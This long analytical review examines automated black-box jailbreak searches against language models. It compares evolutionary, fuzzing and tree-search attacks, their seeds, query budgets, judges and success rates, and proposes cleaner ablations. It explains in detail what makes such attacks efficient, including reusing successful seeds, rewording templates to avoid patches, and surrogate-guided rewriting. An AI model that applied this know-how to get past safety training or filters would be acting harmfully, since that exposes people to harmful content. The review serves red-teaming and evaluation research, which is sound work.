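The test items came from AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful content. Sun and Karafili tested the Llama models with and without their default system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The direct success rate in the table is the share of items that were not refused when sent unaltered.

| Target model | System prompt | Direct | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy |
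|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No | 65.3% | 82.1% | 91.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 0.9% | 23.5% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 13.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | Yes | 19.9% | 100% | 100% |

These targets were old or very small by the time of the conference. Llama-2 and this version of Vicuna date from 2023, and Llama-3.2-1B has about a billion parameters. Success on them is weak evidence of how well the search would do against a leading 2026 model.

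The evolution strategy matched or beat the genetic algorithm in every setting, but it also had 40% more queries. Suppose all items were equally hard and every query had the same chance of success. A search that reached 23.5% in 80 queries would then reach

1 − (1 − 0.235)^(112/80) = 31.3%

in 112 queries, and the evolution strategy reached 30.3%. Without the system prompt, the same calculation predicts 91.0%, and the measured rate was 91.3%. Items of unequal difficulty would gain less from the extra queries, so the evolution strategy may still be a little better per query. The experiment can't show that it is.

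### How much the seeds did

The direct test used one query per item, while the searches could use up to 80 or 112. The rise from 19.9% to 100% on Vicuna therefore combines the effects of more attempts, better starting prompts and evolution.

Most of the search's success on the weaker targets seems to have come from the starting prompts. Sun and Karafili found that the search often reached its best fitness on these targets in the first few generations, and they concluded that the initial population was already strong. Any success in the first generation comes from the starting prompts alone, because selection, crossover and mutation have not yet happened.

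Run times fit this account. The genetic algorithm took about 6.5 seconds per item on Vicuna and 372 seconds on Llama-2 with its system prompt. Vicuna is a retrained version of Llama-2 of the same size, so queries to the two models should take roughly the same time, although longer prompts and replies slow a model down. On average, a search on Vicuna took less than an eighth as long as one on Llama-2, which suggests that the Vicuna searches rarely went beyond one generation.

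Even a late success may come from a prompt that hasn't evolved. In each generation, the genetic algorithm adds as many new prompts as the population holds. If it builds them the same way as the first generation, an added prompt that succeeds in the sixth generation is equivalent to another starting prompt. Sun and Karafili don't report how many successes came from these added prompts.

Their appendices contain the templates, the lengths of the surrounding text and the refusal list, but no ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to measure what it contributes. They plan to ablate the terms of the fitness score in future work but don't mention ablating the starting prompts.

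### Strings in place of requests

AdvBench has two lists, and the main experiment used the less suitable one. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, defines "harmful strings" as texts that an attacker tries to make a model reproduce exactly, and "harmful behaviors" as instructions that a model should refuse. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) gives a death threat as an example of a string and a request for a bomb-making tutorial as an example of a behavior.

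Sun and Karafili describe the 574 strings as instructions and insert them where the request should go. A model can reply to a death threat without refusing or doing harm. This may explain why Llama-2 without a system prompt "failed" on 65.3% of the strings before any attack. In *HarmBench* (2024), which used actual requests and a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies, the same model complied with only 0.8% of direct requests.

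The refusal list includes crisis helplines and phrases of reassurance, so some models had probably answered strings as if they came from people in distress. A sympathetic reply that used none of the listed phrases would count as a successful jailbreak.

The surrounding text can also produce false successes, because a model may discuss the unrelated passage and ignore the request. Sun and Karafili left one kind of text out of the post-prompt to reduce such off-topic replies. They acknowledge that their ASR measures only whether the model refused, which is a general weakness of refusal-based scoring. Here it affects the search as well as the final score, because the program stops at the first non-refusal, even an off-topic one, instead of evolving the prompt further to get a harmful reply.

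### The comparison with AutoDAN

Sun and Karafili compared their search with AutoDAN, an evolutionary attack that produces readable text instead of gibberish. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *AutoDAN* (2023), named it after an early handcrafted jailbreak. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes it as an extension of Lapid and colleagues' genetic search.

AutoDAN starts from several versions of a handcrafted jailbreak, reworded by a language model. Each candidate's fitness is the log probability that the target model would begin its answer with a compliant opening. Calculating this requires the model's token probabilities, so the attack doesn't work with black-box access alone.

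The simpler version of AutoDAN swaps sentences between prompts. The hierarchical version also scores each word based on the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, and replaces near-synonyms elsewhere with high-scoring words. In Sun and Karafili's comparison, the simple version reached 37.9% on Llama-2 and the hierarchical version 61.3%, compared with 23.5% and 30.3% for their own two algorithms. All four methods reached at least 98.7% on Vicuna. Sun and Karafili switched off AutoDAN's rewording by GPT during mutation to match their search, and concluded that theirs was competitive at a comparable query budget.

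The two sets of figures come from different test items. Sun and Karafili say they used the harmful behaviors for this comparison because AutoDAN needs a target opening for each request. But the success rates and run times for their own search are identical to those in the first experiment, down to the second. A success rate of 30.3% is also impossible on the behaviors list, which has 520 entries, because 157 successes would give 30.2% and 158 would give 30.4%. On the 574 strings, 174 successes give 30.3%. AutoDAN's 37.9% matches 197 successes out of 520, but no number out of 574.

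The budgets probably differed too. Liu and colleagues ran AutoDAN for 100 iterations. *CRaFT* (2026) also ran AutoDAN, as a baseline, for 100 steps with a population of 16, which allows up to 1,600 evaluations per request. Sun and Karafili don't state how many generations or candidates they gave AutoDAN.

An earlier version of the work suggests that the limit on generations matters a great deal. Sun (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *Automated Adversarial Prompts Generation Against Black-Box Large Language Models*, reported 32.7% for hierarchical AutoDAN "under the same limit". The black-box evolution strategy did better, at 37.7%, and the genetic algorithm did worse, at 28.7%. AutoDAN's rate is nearly twice as high in the conference paper, close to the 60.8% that Liu and colleagues measured with 100 iterations. Sun and Karafili may have let AutoDAN run for its usual length the second time.

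*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives a sensible rule for comparing searches with unequal budgets, based on an experiment in which one search used a median of 720 evaluations per request and the other 24. A smaller budget is the first explanation to consider when a search does worse, but it can't explain why a search does better. If AutoDAN did have more evaluations, its lead on Llama-2 doesn't show that its method is better or that access to probabilities helps.

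The two attacks may also have faced different system prompts. Sun and Karafili got 23.5% and 30.3% on Llama-2 with its default system prompt, but they don't say whether AutoDAN faced the same one. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2 without one and reported that their genetic algorithm did poorly against strong system prompts. A second paper titled *AutoDAN* (2023), which describes a different, gradient-based attack, notes that Meta's guidance made the system prompt empty by default from August 2023, and that the FastChat software later did the same. An AutoDAN run on default settings could therefore have had no system prompt. In that case, the comparable figures for Sun and Karafili's search would be 82.1% and 91.3%, which are higher than AutoDAN's, though the two attacks were still tested on different items.

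AutoDAN's results vary widely with the set-up. *HarmBench*, which used different requests, a stricter judge and a different model to do the rewording, measured an ASR of 0.5% on Llama-2-7B and 66.0% on Vicuna-7B.

### Transfer to GPT-5

Sun and Karafili also sent their successful prompts, unchanged, to five OpenAI models. On GPT-5, prompts from the Llama-2 searches avoided a refusal 75% to 84% of the time, compared with 25% for prompts from the Vicuna searches. Sun and Karafili suggest that prompts which overcome stronger safety training work on a wider range of models.

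The two groups of prompts cover different strings because the search succeeded on every string with Vicuna but only on a minority with Llama-2, probably the easier ones. The counts below show the number of strings behind each rate, based on the results of the first experiment.

| Source of the prompts | Strings tested | Non-refusals from GPT-5 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, genetic algorithm | 135 | 113 | 83.7% |
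| Llama-2, evolution strategy | 174 | 130 | 74.7% |
| Vicuna, genetic algorithm | 574 | 146 | 25.4% |
| Vicuna, evolution strategy | 574 | 145 | 25.3% |

The Vicuna prompts succeeded against GPT-5 on more strings in total. With the genetic algorithm, their 146 successes could include all 135 strings that the Llama-2 prompts covered. A fair comparison would use only the strings for which both groups have a prompt.

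The results on GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, are better evidence for Sun and Karafili's explanation. The genetic algorithm's Vicuna prompts succeeded on only about 25 of 574 strings, so they succeeded on at most about 25 of the 135 shared strings, or 19%. The Llama-2 prompts succeeded on 40 of those 135, or 30%, so easier strings can't account for the whole difference. But the Llama-2 prompts also had more surrounding text, which might help on its own.

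None of these tests had a baseline. Sun and Karafili didn't report how often the OpenAI models refused the plain strings, or how well the starting prompts worked before any evolution. They also cut replies off at 128 tokens, so a refusal later in the reply would have gone unnoticed.

### An ablation that would separate seeds from search

Liu and colleagues ran part of the missing experiment on AutoDAN, using Llama-2 without a system prompt. The handcrafted jailbreak alone succeeded on 2.3% of requests. A genetic algorithm that started from an ordinary instruction of similar length reached 27.3%, and one that started from the handcrafted jailbreak reached 41.5%, 14 percentage points more. In another test, on 100 requests, the ASR was 51% when a language model reworded the starting prompts and 33% when a program only swapped in synonyms.

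These figures don't show how much evolution adds to good seeds, because the handcrafted jailbreak had one attempt per request while the searches had up to 100 iterations. Hundreds of unevolved rewordings might have done as well as the evolved prompts. AutoDAN's fitness score also uses token probabilities. A black-box search gets less information from each refusal, so it might depend more on its seeds.

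A clean experiment would combine four kinds of starting prompt with three kinds of search. The starting prompts would be the bare request, the request in a template, the request with surrounding text, and the request with both. The first search would send a new starting prompt with each query and use the replies only to decide when to stop. The second would evolve the prompts as usual. The third would also evolve them, but with the fitness scores shuffled among the candidates, so that selection and mutation continued without useful feedback.

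| Comparison with the same number of queries | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Bare requests or full seeds, both without evolution | The seeds' own contribution |
| Template with or without surrounding text | The contribution of the surrounding text |
| Fresh full seeds or evolved full seeds | What evolution adds to the seeds |
| Real scores or shuffled scores | What the search learns from replies |

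Every version should have the same limit on target queries and the same test for success. *OrchJail* (2026), on attacks against image-generating agents, kept both the same when it replaced its specially written seeds with the original requests. The search then used more queries on poor prompts. An experiment on Sun and Karafili's method would have to leave newcomers out of the evolving versions, or it would again mix fresh seeds with evolved ones. The researchers should also choose the length of the surrounding text on a separate set of requests and report how many queries this takes.

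Recording the query at which each attack succeeds would give the ASR at every budget up to the limit. Seeds may matter most when queries are scarce, as *DMT-Attack* (2026) found with attacks on models that control robots. When the new search had only three rounds, a starting point from an earlier search raised the success rate from 0% to 33.3%, the largest gain at any budget tested. The earlier search used 200 trial runs, which should be included in the total if an attacker can't reuse them.

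Researchers can measure crossover separately by following the ablations in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025). In each round, the full search made five new prompts by crossover and five by mutation, while each ablation made all ten by one method. Each version ran five times. Both ablations progressed more slowly than the full search, and crossover alone was the slowest. Crossover might contribute even less in Sun and Karafili's search, where swapping templates usually exchanges one rewording for another.

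The test items should be AdvBench's behaviors or other real requests, and a judge should check whether each reply answers the request. If the target doesn't refuse but the judge rejects its reply, the search should continue. The target also has to leave room for improvement, which rules out Vicuna and Llama-3.2-1B because the full method already succeeds on nearly everything at these budgets. Of the five original settings, Llama-2 with its system prompt is the best choice, but a newer model of intermediate difficulty would be more informative.

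Twelve versions, each run twice on 100 requests with up to 112 queries per request, would take at most 268,800 queries. Sun and Karafili report close to that many evaluations for their own work. If fresh seeds did as well as evolved ones, an attacker could drop the fitness score and send all the queries at once.

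## What different starting points change

How many queries a good seed saves depends on how much the search can learn from failed prompts. A search can recover from a poor start with fairly few queries if failed prompts get different scores, but it may never recover if they all score the same. A puzzle that doesn't involve a language model shows how large this difference can be.

### The same head start on two puzzles

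A program has to find a hidden string of 100 bits. It keeps one string, copies it and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/100. One query returns the number of correct bits in the copy, and the copy replaces the original if it has at least as many.

Suppose *i* of the *n* bits are wrong. The copy improves if it flips one wrong bit and leaves the rest alone, and the chance of that is at least *i*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. The next improvement therefore takes at most *en*/*i* queries on average. Adding up these waits, from the *k* wrong bits at the start down to the last one, gives the standard upper bound:

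expected queries ≤ *e* × *n* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) = *e* × *n* × *H*ₖ

A random string has about 50 wrong bits, so the bound is about 1,220 queries. With 5 wrong bits it is about 620. The second start is ten times closer, but the bound only halves because the corrections it skips are the ones that need the fewest queries. With 50 bits wrong, the next improvement takes at most about 5 queries, while correcting the last wrong bit takes up to 272.

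If the program is told whether the whole string is correct but not how close it is, it can only keep trying altered copies of its starting string.

| Wrong bits at the start | Queries if the score counts correct bits (upper bound) | Queries if every failure looks alike (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 270 |
| 2 | 408 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 620 | 26 billion |
| 50 | 1,220 | about 10^30, by guessing whole strings at random |

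Jailbreak searches fall somewhere between these two columns. The more alike the refusals look, the more the outcome depends on the seed.

### Human-written templates and an empty pool

Jiahao Yu and colleagues introduced GPTFuzzer in 2023. It adapted fuzzing, a software-testing method in which a tester feeds a program altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. GPTFuzzer started from a pool of human-written templates. A language model altered them, and any new template that produced a harmful reply joined the pool. To choose the next template, GPTFuzzer balanced those that had often worked against those it had rarely tried.

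The fuzzer in *Papillon* (2024) starts with an empty pool of templates. A helper model writes up to ten new templates for each request, and the ones that succeed go into the pool. Each remaining request then gets up to 90 more queries, in which the helper can also adapt templates from the pool. The later searches therefore have seeds, but these come from requests that turned out to be easy.

With a limit of 100 queries per request, Papillon succeeded on 80% of requests against GPT-4, compared with 22% for GPTFuzzer. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo the rates were close, at 90% and 88%. Papillon's helper also tailors each template to the request, which GPTFuzzer doesn't do, so these results don't show that starting with an empty pool is better than starting with a full one.

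Human-written templates also tend to be long. In a small test on ten requests with GPT-4, GPTFuzzer needed about half as many queries as PAIR to reach a 30% success rate (45 vs. 85), but it cost about twice as much ($22.55 vs. $11.78). Its prompts averaged 534 tokens, compared with 68 for PAIR.

*Papillon* also tested its fuzzer without the first phase, so that the fuzzer could draw on the pool from the start. The paper averaged queries over successful requests only. The last column of the table recalculates the averages, counting each failure as the full 100 queries.

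| Target model | ASR without → with the first phase | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures counted as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46% → 58% | 23.6 → 37.4 | 64.8 → 63.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% → 90% | 21.7 → 22.9 | 32.6 → 30.6 |
| GPT-4 | 74% → 80% | 19.8 → 27.2 | 40.6 → 41.8 |
| Gemini-Pro | 72% → 82% | 18.9 → 25.0 | 41.6 → 38.5 |

The first phase makes the attack slower when only successes are counted. When failures are included, the total number of queries barely changes and the attack succeeds on more requests. These gains may be due to chance. In another test, Papillon's success rate on Gemini-Pro fell from 82% to 68% when the limit rose from 100 to 150 queries. A higher limit can't lower the success rate within a single run, so separate runs must vary by about 14 percentage points, and none of the gains in the table is larger than that.

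### Templates evolved on a sample of requests

A searcher with many requests can improve a set of templates once and reuse it for every request. *LLM-Virus* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) filtered a public collection for human-written templates that were short, varied and unlikely to trigger a refusal on their own. It then evolved a population of ten for ten generations, using GPT-4o for crossover and mutation. A template's fitness was its success rate on 13 of the 520 requests in AdvBench (2.5%), chosen by clustering to represent the rest. Finally, it tested the evolved templates on the full set.

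In the first generation, which contained only the seeds, the average template succeeded on 11.5% of the sampled requests on GPT-4o. By the end, the average was 26.9%. It rose from 20.8% to 29.3% on Claude 3.5 and from 54.6% to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Part of each rise comes from selection, which discards the worst seeds and would raise the average even if no new template beat the best old one. The sample is also small, with ten templates tested on 13 requests for a total of 130 replies, so the GPT-4o averages represent 15 and 35 successes.

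Yu and colleagues also give a formula for the total number of model calls. For a population of *N*, *G* generations, a sample of *r* requests and a full set of *R* requests, it is

calls = *N* × [*G* × (2 + *r*) + *R*]

The 2 in the formula counts the crossover and mutation calls used to make each new template. With the AdvBench settings, the total is 10 × [10 × 15 + 520] = 6,700 calls, compared with 57,400 if fitness were measured on all 520 requests. Yu and colleagues approximate this ratio as the sample's share of the requests, 2.5%, but their formula gives 12%. The ratio is higher because the final test runs all ten templates on all 520 requests, which takes 5,200 of the 6,700 calls. A searcher who kept only the best template would need 1,300 target queries to evolve it and then one per request.

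### Populations that a program creates

Two searches from 2026 generate their first population instead of drawing it from a stock of ready-made prompts. In *Obscure but Effective*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) define each candidate as a set of choices in eight categories, which an attacker model turns into a prompt. The first population of five is random, except that the options in each category appear about equally often. The program shuffles the options, deals one to each candidate, and reshuffles if it runs out. With five candidates and five options, each option appears exactly once, whereas independent random draws would miss about a third of the options on average.

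Huang and colleagues jailbroke each of six models on all 50 of their AdvBench requests, with averages of 1.12 to 2.38 queries. If these are single queries, most searches ended within the first five candidates, before the optimiser had changed anything. If they are rounds of five queries, the true counts could be up to five times higher.

The ablation doesn't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the optimiser. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, success rose from 18% with only the paper's unusual writing style to 60% with the eight categories and 100% with the optimiser. But if a random set of choices works 60% of the time, five independent draws would break about 99% of equally difficult requests. A well-spread random start could therefore explain most of the rise from 60% to 100% without any optimisation.

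Huang and colleagues also reran GPTFuzzer on the same six models, where its success rate ranged from 0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 52% on Grok-3. On Grok-3 it averaged only 1.32 queries, so its successes there must have come from the human-written seeds or from templates one or two alterations away from them.

*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoJail, a search in which each candidate is a reversible way of encoding a request, together with instructions for decoding it. To create the first population, EvoJail starts with five simple schemes from earlier research and has a language model write ten new ones, with instructions to keep the general style of an original scheme but change its logic. In later generations, the instructions also include whether each parent did better or worse than its own parents.

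EvoJail runs for 20 generations with ten new candidates in each, and tests every candidate on ten requests. Including the first population, that comes to about 2,100 target queries, or 210 per request. This is far more than the other methods use, but EvoJail produces a set of strategies that a searcher can apply to new requests.

Hong and colleagues combined between 3 and 16 of these strategies and took the best result on each request. Success rose as the set grew, but by less each time. They see this as proof that the strategies are varied, but repeated attempts with a single strategy can produce the same curve, as in the Best-of-N results. A better test would compare 16 strategies used once each with the best one used 16 times.

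### Reuse across requests

A search that must jailbreak a model on many requests can also use its own successes as starting points. In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues called this self-transfer. Their random search altered a string of tokens at the end of the prompt, and a string that worked on an easy request became the starting point for harder ones. The search also used token probabilities, so it needed more than black-box access.

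*Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks* (Gohil, 2025) describes JCB, an attack that needs only the text of the target's replies. JCB starts with 20 seeds that a language model wrote once, and it uses the same 20 against every target. For each query, it picks one of the seeds and a random request that it hasn't broken yet, replaces some of the seed's words with synonyms, and sends the result. The chance of picking a seed is proportional to its weight, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each success, so a seed that works on one request is more likely to be tried on the others.

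Gohil added the components one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the 400 requests in HarmBench:

| Version of JCB | ASR |
|---|---|
| Seeds written on all ten themes of earlier jailbreaks | 59% |
| Seeds written on the two most successful themes | 66% |
| The same, with weights that learn from successes | 70.5% |
| The same, with synonym swaps | 76.75% |

Only the increase from 66% to 70.5% measures the effect of reuse. The seeds produced most of the success before the search learned anything, and choosing better themes added more than learning did. However, the ablation covers one fairly weak model and doesn't show how many queries each component saved.

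Across five Llama models, JCB's successes took 3.4 queries on average, compared with about 64 for PAIR. Both averages exclude queries used on failed requests. JCB can use up to 4,000 queries in total across the 400 requests. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 148 of them (37%), with an average of 4.7 queries per success. If it used the whole budget, that average rises to about 27 when failures are included.

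In *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe EMJO, in which an attacker, an analyser and a judge share a bank of successful prompts and reusable strategy patterns. The bank carries over from one task to the next. Compared with earlier black-box attacks, EMJO reduced the average number of queries by a factor of up to 7.9 and raised the success rate by up to 11 percentage points. These are best-case figures for the whole system. Measuring the bank's own contribution would require comparing EMJO with a full bank to EMJO with an empty one.

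### When an upfront search pays for itself

Suppose preparing the seeds takes *S* target queries. Each request then takes *q*₁ queries on average instead of *q*₀. For *R* requests, the total is *S* + *R* × *q*₁ with preparation and *R* × *q*₀ without it. The two are equal when

*R* = *S* / (*q*₀ − *q*₁)

and preparation saves queries beyond that point. The 1,300 queries that *LLM-Virus* spends on evolution would pay off after 130 requests if they reduced the average from 20 to 10. If they reduced it by EMJO's best factor, say from 39.5 to 5, they would pay off after 38.

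Both averages have to include failures. Suppose better seeds reduce the average successful search from 20 queries to 5, but half of all requests fail under either search and use the full budget of 100. The overall averages are then 60 and 52.5. Better seeds save 7.5 queries per request instead of 15, so it takes 173 requests to recover the 1,300 queries instead of 87.

Some preparation takes too many queries for any ordinary test. AutoDAN-Turbo, another attack that builds up a library of strategies, can use up to 360,000 queries on one target model, according to Gohil. Its successes on the five Llama models then took 8.5 queries on average, compared with PAIR's 64. If all 360,000 count as preparation, AutoDAN-Turbo would need about 6,500 requests to break even with PAIR, or 16 times as many as HarmBench contains. It also succeeds on more requests, which may justify the preparation for a tester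 who cares more about success rate than query count.

An attacker with a single request gains from preparation only if *S* is smaller than the saving on that request, which will be rare. A company that tests hundreds of requests on every release has much more to gain. But if a new release makes the old seeds useless, the company has to spend *S* again, so it should compare *S* with the savings only on the requests it can test before that happens.

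JCB and Papillon avoid a separate preparation stage on the target. JCB adjusts the weights of its 20 fixed seeds while it attacks the requests, and Papillon adds successful templates to its pool. An attacker can also prepare on another model, which uses no target queries but gives weaker seeds. In *Papillon*'s tests, prompts found on Vicuna worked on GPT-4 only 6% of the time, and prompts found on GPT-3.5 Turbo worked 10% of the time.

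### Speed and diversity

A search that uses only the most successful starting template can miss requests that a weaker one would break. Suppose template A works on 60% of requests and never works on the rest, however many times it is tried. Template B works on only 20%, but half of those are requests A can't break. Trying A once, then B if A fails, raises the success rate from 60% to 70%, with an average of 1.4 queries per request.

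Gohil's comparison of selection rules shows that relying too heavily on one seed can lower the success rate. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, JCB succeeded 76.75% of the time with weighted random choice and 70.25% with a rule that gives extra credit to rarely tried seeds. It succeeded only 38.75% of the time with the ε-greedy rule, which uses the seed with the best record so far, except for an occasional random pick. This was worse than the 66% JCB reached with no learning, probably because the search settled on a seed that did well early and kept using it on requests that needed a different one. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper gives the same 38.75% for an unrelated test of a different judge, and one of the two figures may be a copying error.

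Weighted random choice can also narrow the search, but more slowly. If one of JCB's 20 seeds has 19 successes and the others have none, its weight is 20 out of a total of 39, so it gets just over half of the queries. The other seeds can still be chosen, but a seed that was lucky early can keep its lead for a long time.

In an evolutionary search, the same problem is called premature convergence. Descendants of one early success fill the population, and crossover between near-copies, such as Sun and Karafili's reworded templates, produces little new. A strong seed makes this more likely because its descendants outcompete weaker candidates before those can improve.

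The newer searches preserve variety in several ways. Huang and colleagues avoid testing the same combination of choices twice and make large random jumps when several rounds bring no improvement. EvoJail ranks candidates by the fluency of the model's replies as well as by success, so it can keep a less successful candidate if the replies are more fluent. Each of these measures uses some queries on candidates that look worse at the time.

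That spending may be wasted for an attacker who needs one answer, but a tester learns little from finding the same weakness 50 times.

### Seeds that developers have already patched

Public templates have another disadvantage, which is that developers can read them too. The clearest evidence comes from HarmBench results on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Yu and colleagues list next to their own:

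| Attack | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent directly | 21.3% | 33.0% |
| Human-written templates | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| Evolved template from *LLM-Virus* | 71.8% | 53.8% |

The newer version answered more of the direct requests, so it hadn't become more cautious in general. But the human-written templates almost stopped working, which suggests that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. An attacker did better on the newer version with no template than with a well-known one. Static templates are much less useful against the leading models of 2026.

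The evolved template became somewhat less effective but still worked on more than half of the requests, even though it was derived from templates in a public collection. Patched seeds can therefore still be useful if the search moves far enough away from them, which takes extra queries.

Gohil avoided public prompts because developers had probably defended against them. JCB's seeds were new stories on the two most successful themes of older jailbreaks. Even without learning or synonym swaps, they reached 66% on the November version. The comparison with 2.8% is not like for like, since JCB could make several attempts at a request, but it suggests the patch covered the wording of the old templates more than the ideas behind them.

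New wording helps more against some models than others. With the full method and the same 20 seeds, JCB succeeded on 86.25% of requests against DeepSeek-V3.1, 24.5% against GPT-4.1 and 8.75% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A searcher can't know in advance which of these a new target will resemble, but can find out with a few trial queries per seed before starting a long search.

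## Search methods compared at equal query budgets

After its first prompts, a search can use its next query to try a new idea or improve an old one. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared four search methods at ten queries per request and found large differences in success. Its own method, JSB, did best. JSB uses detailed feedback on every reply, but ten queries leave little room to act on it, so its lead probably comes mainly from varied opening prompts and from how it picks its best reply.

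### How each method spends a query

PAIR (Patrick Chao and colleagues, 2023) runs its rewriting loop in several independent parallel threads. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 10, and the attacker model receives both the reply and its score before it rewrites the prompt. Tan and colleagues ran PAIR with 30 threads of up to three prompts each, or at most 90 queries.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which Anay Mehrotra and colleagues published the same year, builds a tree by writing several new versions of each prompt, and prunes it twice. Before querying the target, TAP uses a helper model to discard versions that no longer match the original request. After the target replies, it keeps only the highest-scoring prompts. In this comparison, TAP wrote four new versions of each prompt and kept at most ten prompts at each level of the tree.

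AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) first attacks a set of practice requests and summarises what worked as a library of strategies. In the real attack, a text-embedding model picks strategies from the library for the attacker model to use. Tan and colleagues built a library of 55 strategies from 150 requests to Llama-2-7B and used it unchanged on every target. *CoP* (2025), which proposes a rival method, says that AutoDAN-Turbo has to rebuild its library for each target, which is expensive on a paid service. If so, reusing one library put AutoDAN-Turbo at a disadvantage in this test.

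JSB runs six threads and chooses among six instructions that its designers wrote for the attacker model. Four of them call for a different approach to the request, and two call for a better answer from an approach that already works. The judge is Jev, an evaluation model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing out a verdict. JSB scores each reply as

score = probability that the reply attempts the request × how specific the reply is

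where both terms run from 0 to 1. A reply that almost certainly attempts the request (0.9) but contains only general statements (1/3) scores 0.3, and a clear refusal scores close to 0. The search stops when a reply reaches 0.7.

If a thread's score rises and the target is attempting the request, the next prompt asks for more detail or a more complete answer, depending on which is weaker. Otherwise, the thread switches to an instruction it hasn't tried. A thread that has tried all six instructions and is still stuck restarts from the best conversation any thread has found.

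### Results at ten queries

All four searches used Mixtral-8x7B as the attacker model on 100 requests from AdvBench. The table gives the average success rate across five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the rate on Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant of three small commercial models. The two middle columns divide the ten queries into first attempts and follow-ups. Tan and colleagues don't report this division, but it follows from their settings if parallel threads take turns and TAP's tree grows from a single starting point.

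| Method | First attempts | Follow-ups | ASR on five open models | ASR on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSB | 6 | 4 | 84.4% | 19% |
| TAP | 4 | 6 | 72.6% | 15% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 4% |
| PAIR | 10 | 0 | 58.8% | 2% |

JSB also came first on the other two commercial models, with 66% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% on GPT-4.1 mini. It came first again on the five open models with a second set of requests. Each figure for a single target is based on 100 requests. On Claude Haiku 5.5, JSB's lead over TAP is four requests, which could easily be chance. The lead on the open models is more reliable because JSB came first in all ten combinations of model and request set.

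PAIR ran with 30 threads, so its first 30 queries were all first attempts and it made no rewrites within the budget. The experiment therefore tested repeated sampling from an attacker model, not the rewriting PAIR is known for. With three threads, PAIR would have made seven rewrites within the same budget.

JSB had little chance to refine its prompts either. With ten queries split among six threads, no thread gets more than two, and the second is a refinement only if the first made some progress. After a refusal, the thread changes its approach, effectively starting over. A thread can restart from the best conversation only after trying all six instructions, which can't happen before query 37 because the threads take turns.

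The results at five queries also suggest that refinement contributed little to JSB's lead. The first five queries are all first attempts, and JSB was already 12, 13 and 14 percentage points ahead of the best rival on Qwen2.5-7B, Baichuan2-7B and Gemma2-9B. At ten queries, when feedback was available, its leads on these models were 10, 18 and 5 points, slightly smaller on average.

Refinement may matter more on harder targets with larger budgets. On Claude Haiku 5.5, JSB's success rate rose from 14% at five queries to 31% at 40, when each thread had six or seven turns. TAP reached 25% with 40 queries. On the open models, an extra 30 queries raised JSB's average only from 84.4% to 86.8%.

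### Choosing which reply to submit

Part of JSB's lead may come from its judge. Tan and colleagues had each method submit one reply, either the one it stopped on or the one its own judge scored highest, and HarmBench's classifier checked only that reply. A search can therefore find a working prompt and still fail by submitting the reply to a different prompt.

JSB used Jev to choose its reply, PAIR and TAP used GPT-4o mini, and AutoDAN-Turbo used a scorer based on Google's Gemma. A simple test would be to have Jev choose among the ten replies PAIR had already received, which would need no further target queries.

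When Tan and colleagues raised JSB's stopping threshold from 0.7 to 0.8, average success on the open models rose from 87.8% to 90.6%, and the average search grew from 8.9 queries to 13.0. At the lower threshold, some searches had stopped at replies that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 but didn't satisfy HarmBench's classifier. With a threshold of 0.9, searches averaged 22.3 queries and success didn't improve further.

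A second measure, StrongREJECT, rates how useful a reply is to someone with harmful intent. JSB also scored highest on this measure, averaging 0.833 on the AdvBench requests, but TAP (0.725) was barely ahead of PAIR (0.716). TAP led PAIR by nearly 14 points under HarmBench's classifier, so the size of its lead depends on the judge.

The ranking of methods also depends on the attacker model. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna-13B on one target, Qwen2.5-7B, TAP's success rate fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%, which put TAP below PAIR. JSB's fell only from 86% to 78%. Its ready-made instructions probably help, since they leave the attacker model less to work out.

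Tan and colleagues also applied filters to the final prompts and replies on Qwen2.5-7B. The filters were not active during the searches, so the searches could not adapt to them. A filter for improbable text stopped nothing. Llama Guard reduced JSB's success from 86% to 47% when it checked prompts and to 28% when it checked replies. A filter based on Jev reduced every method's success to between 1% and 4%. For JSB this result is almost automatic, because the filter blocks any reply that scores at least 0.5 and JSB stops only when a reply scores 0.7.

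### Feedback from a surrogate model

A search can also get feedback without querying the target. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) does this with TriageFuzz, which runs each candidate prompt through a surrogate, a separate open model that stands in for the target and whose internal activity the searcher can read. TriageFuzz uses the surrogate to estimate how likely the prompt is to cause a refusal and which words contribute most to that likelihood. An attacker model then rewrites those words and adjusts the rest of the sentence to fit.

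The program sends the new versions to the target and stops if one succeeds. If they all fail, the versions with the lowest refusal estimates get the most rewrites in the next round. The search can rank the versions even if the target refuses them all in the same words, because the ranking comes from the surrogate.

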